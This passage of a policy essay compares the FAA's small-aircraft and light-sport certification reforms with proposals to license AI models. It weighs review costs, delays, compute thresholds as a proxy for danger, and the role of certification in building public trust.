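The FAA has accepted part of the criticism. Flying's *Part 23* reported that the committee rewriting the small-aircraft rules hoped to halve both fatal accidents and the cost of certification. Congress set a deadline of December 31, 2015, which the FAA missed. AVweb's *Why the Part 23 Rewrite Delay Matters* argued that the delay was holding back safety technology as well as new airplanes. The new rule, which took effect in August 2017, replaced many detailed design requirements with required outcomes and let manufacturers use consensus standards to show how they achieved those outcomes.

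Nobody can say with confidence whether the rule achieved its goals. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, found that the FAA had no measures of the rule's effects and no plan to develop any. According to Air Facts, a casual observer would be "hard pressed to notice" a difference. The rewrite also didn't make novel aircraft easy to approve. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, August 2026) describes a bill to speed up the certification of electric air taxis. The bill would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue papers it agrees on with manufacturers.

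The light-sport rule of July 2025 removed the fixed weight limit and allows airplanes with four seats and speeds of up to 250 knots, still without a type certificate. A manufacturer could therefore sell a useful family airplane under consensus standards. The FAA hopes the looser rules will improve safety by leading some pilots to choose light-sport airplanes over experimental ones.

The arithmetic is simple. According to Dourado, pilots fly experimental aircraft about six times as many hours as light-sport ones. Suppose experimental flying has twice the fatal accident rate:

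before: 6 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 13

If a third of the experimental hours move to light-sport aircraft:

after: 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11

Fatal accidents would fall by about 15% without the FAA tightening any rule, but they could rise if the new category drew pilots away from safer airplanes or led many more people to fly. The changes to aircraft certification took effect only in July 2026, so there is little evidence yet. The rule will be a better test of Tabarrok's theory than the light-sport airplanes of 2004, which were too small and slow to replace a Cessna 172. If approval before sale is the main obstacle, many new four-seaters should appear over the next decade.

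### What carries over to AI

The cost of certification would matter much less to leading AI developers than to makers of small airplanes. A developer trains a model once and can serve it to millions of customers. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so a $50 million review would cost less than 0.1% of that. A start-up would find it much harder to pay.

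Delay would matter more for AI than for aircraft, because the FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new aircraft, while leading AI developers release new models every few months. Review also delays the benefits of improved models, some of which concern safety. Suppose doctors consult a model 10 million times a month and it makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 consultations. If a new version makes half as many mistakes, a three-month review means 15,000 more dangerous mistakes than an immediate release. This is a strong argument for a fast route for safety improvements, but a weaker one against reviewing a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

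An agency for AI would also have the FAA's lopsided incentives. The public would notice a disaster caused by a model the agency had approved, but not a medical discovery that its review delayed by a year. Congress could push the agency to work faster by setting deadlines and requiring it to report the losses caused by its delays. But under that pressure, the agency might rely on developers as heavily as the FAA relied on Boeing.

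The supersonic ban shows the risk of regulating a proxy instead of the harm itself. The FAA used speed as a proxy for noise for half a century, even as engineers learned to make supersonic flight quieter. AI bills use training compute as a proxy for danger, and under the FRONTIER Act only Congress could lower the threshold if smaller models became dangerous. A threshold that expired after a few years would force Congress to look at the evidence again.

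A compute threshold leaves room for something like experimental aircraft, since researchers could try new methods on small models without permission and developers could apply them to larger ones later. The comparison is less reassuring for powerful models with published weights, because anyone who modifies a dangerous one can harm strangers anywhere, while the builder of a dangerous airplane mostly risks his own life and the FAA can keep him away from cities. An exemption for AI experiments should therefore depend on how much harm the model could do and whether the developer can contain it, not on whether the developer is an amateur.

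Rules can also speed up innovation. A researcher from UC Berkeley's AI Security Initiative argued in Fortune (2020) that a hands-off policy would hold back AI in aircraft, because existing safety rules don't fit the technology and need rewriting. That argument applies to AI used in aviation, medicine and other fields that already require approval. It doesn't show that requiring approval would speed up developers of general-purpose models, who can release them without anyone's permission.

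The better argument that certification can help an industry grow is that it can build public trust. Almost three million Americans fly every day, and most don't understand how the airplane works, according to a Fortune article on reporting AI incidents. Tolusic would hold airplanes to the same safety standard as cars. People in American cars die at a rate of roughly one per 200 million miles traveled. At that rate, the 750 billion miles that passengers fly within the United States each year would lead to about 3,750 deaths, equivalent to a crash that killed 150 people every two weeks. The airlines would probably lose most of their customers.

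AI companies have attracted hundreds of millions of users without a federal certificate, so they don't need one to win customers. Distrust may still slow them down. Kahn reported that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for adding to the hostility to AI that drives opposition to new data centers. Amodei replied that the industry had a deeper problem with trust and would have to deliver real benefits, such as cures for cancer. A certificate might help if people trusted it. Airlines earned the public's confidence through decades of safe flights, but an AI agency would issue its first certificates without a comparable record.
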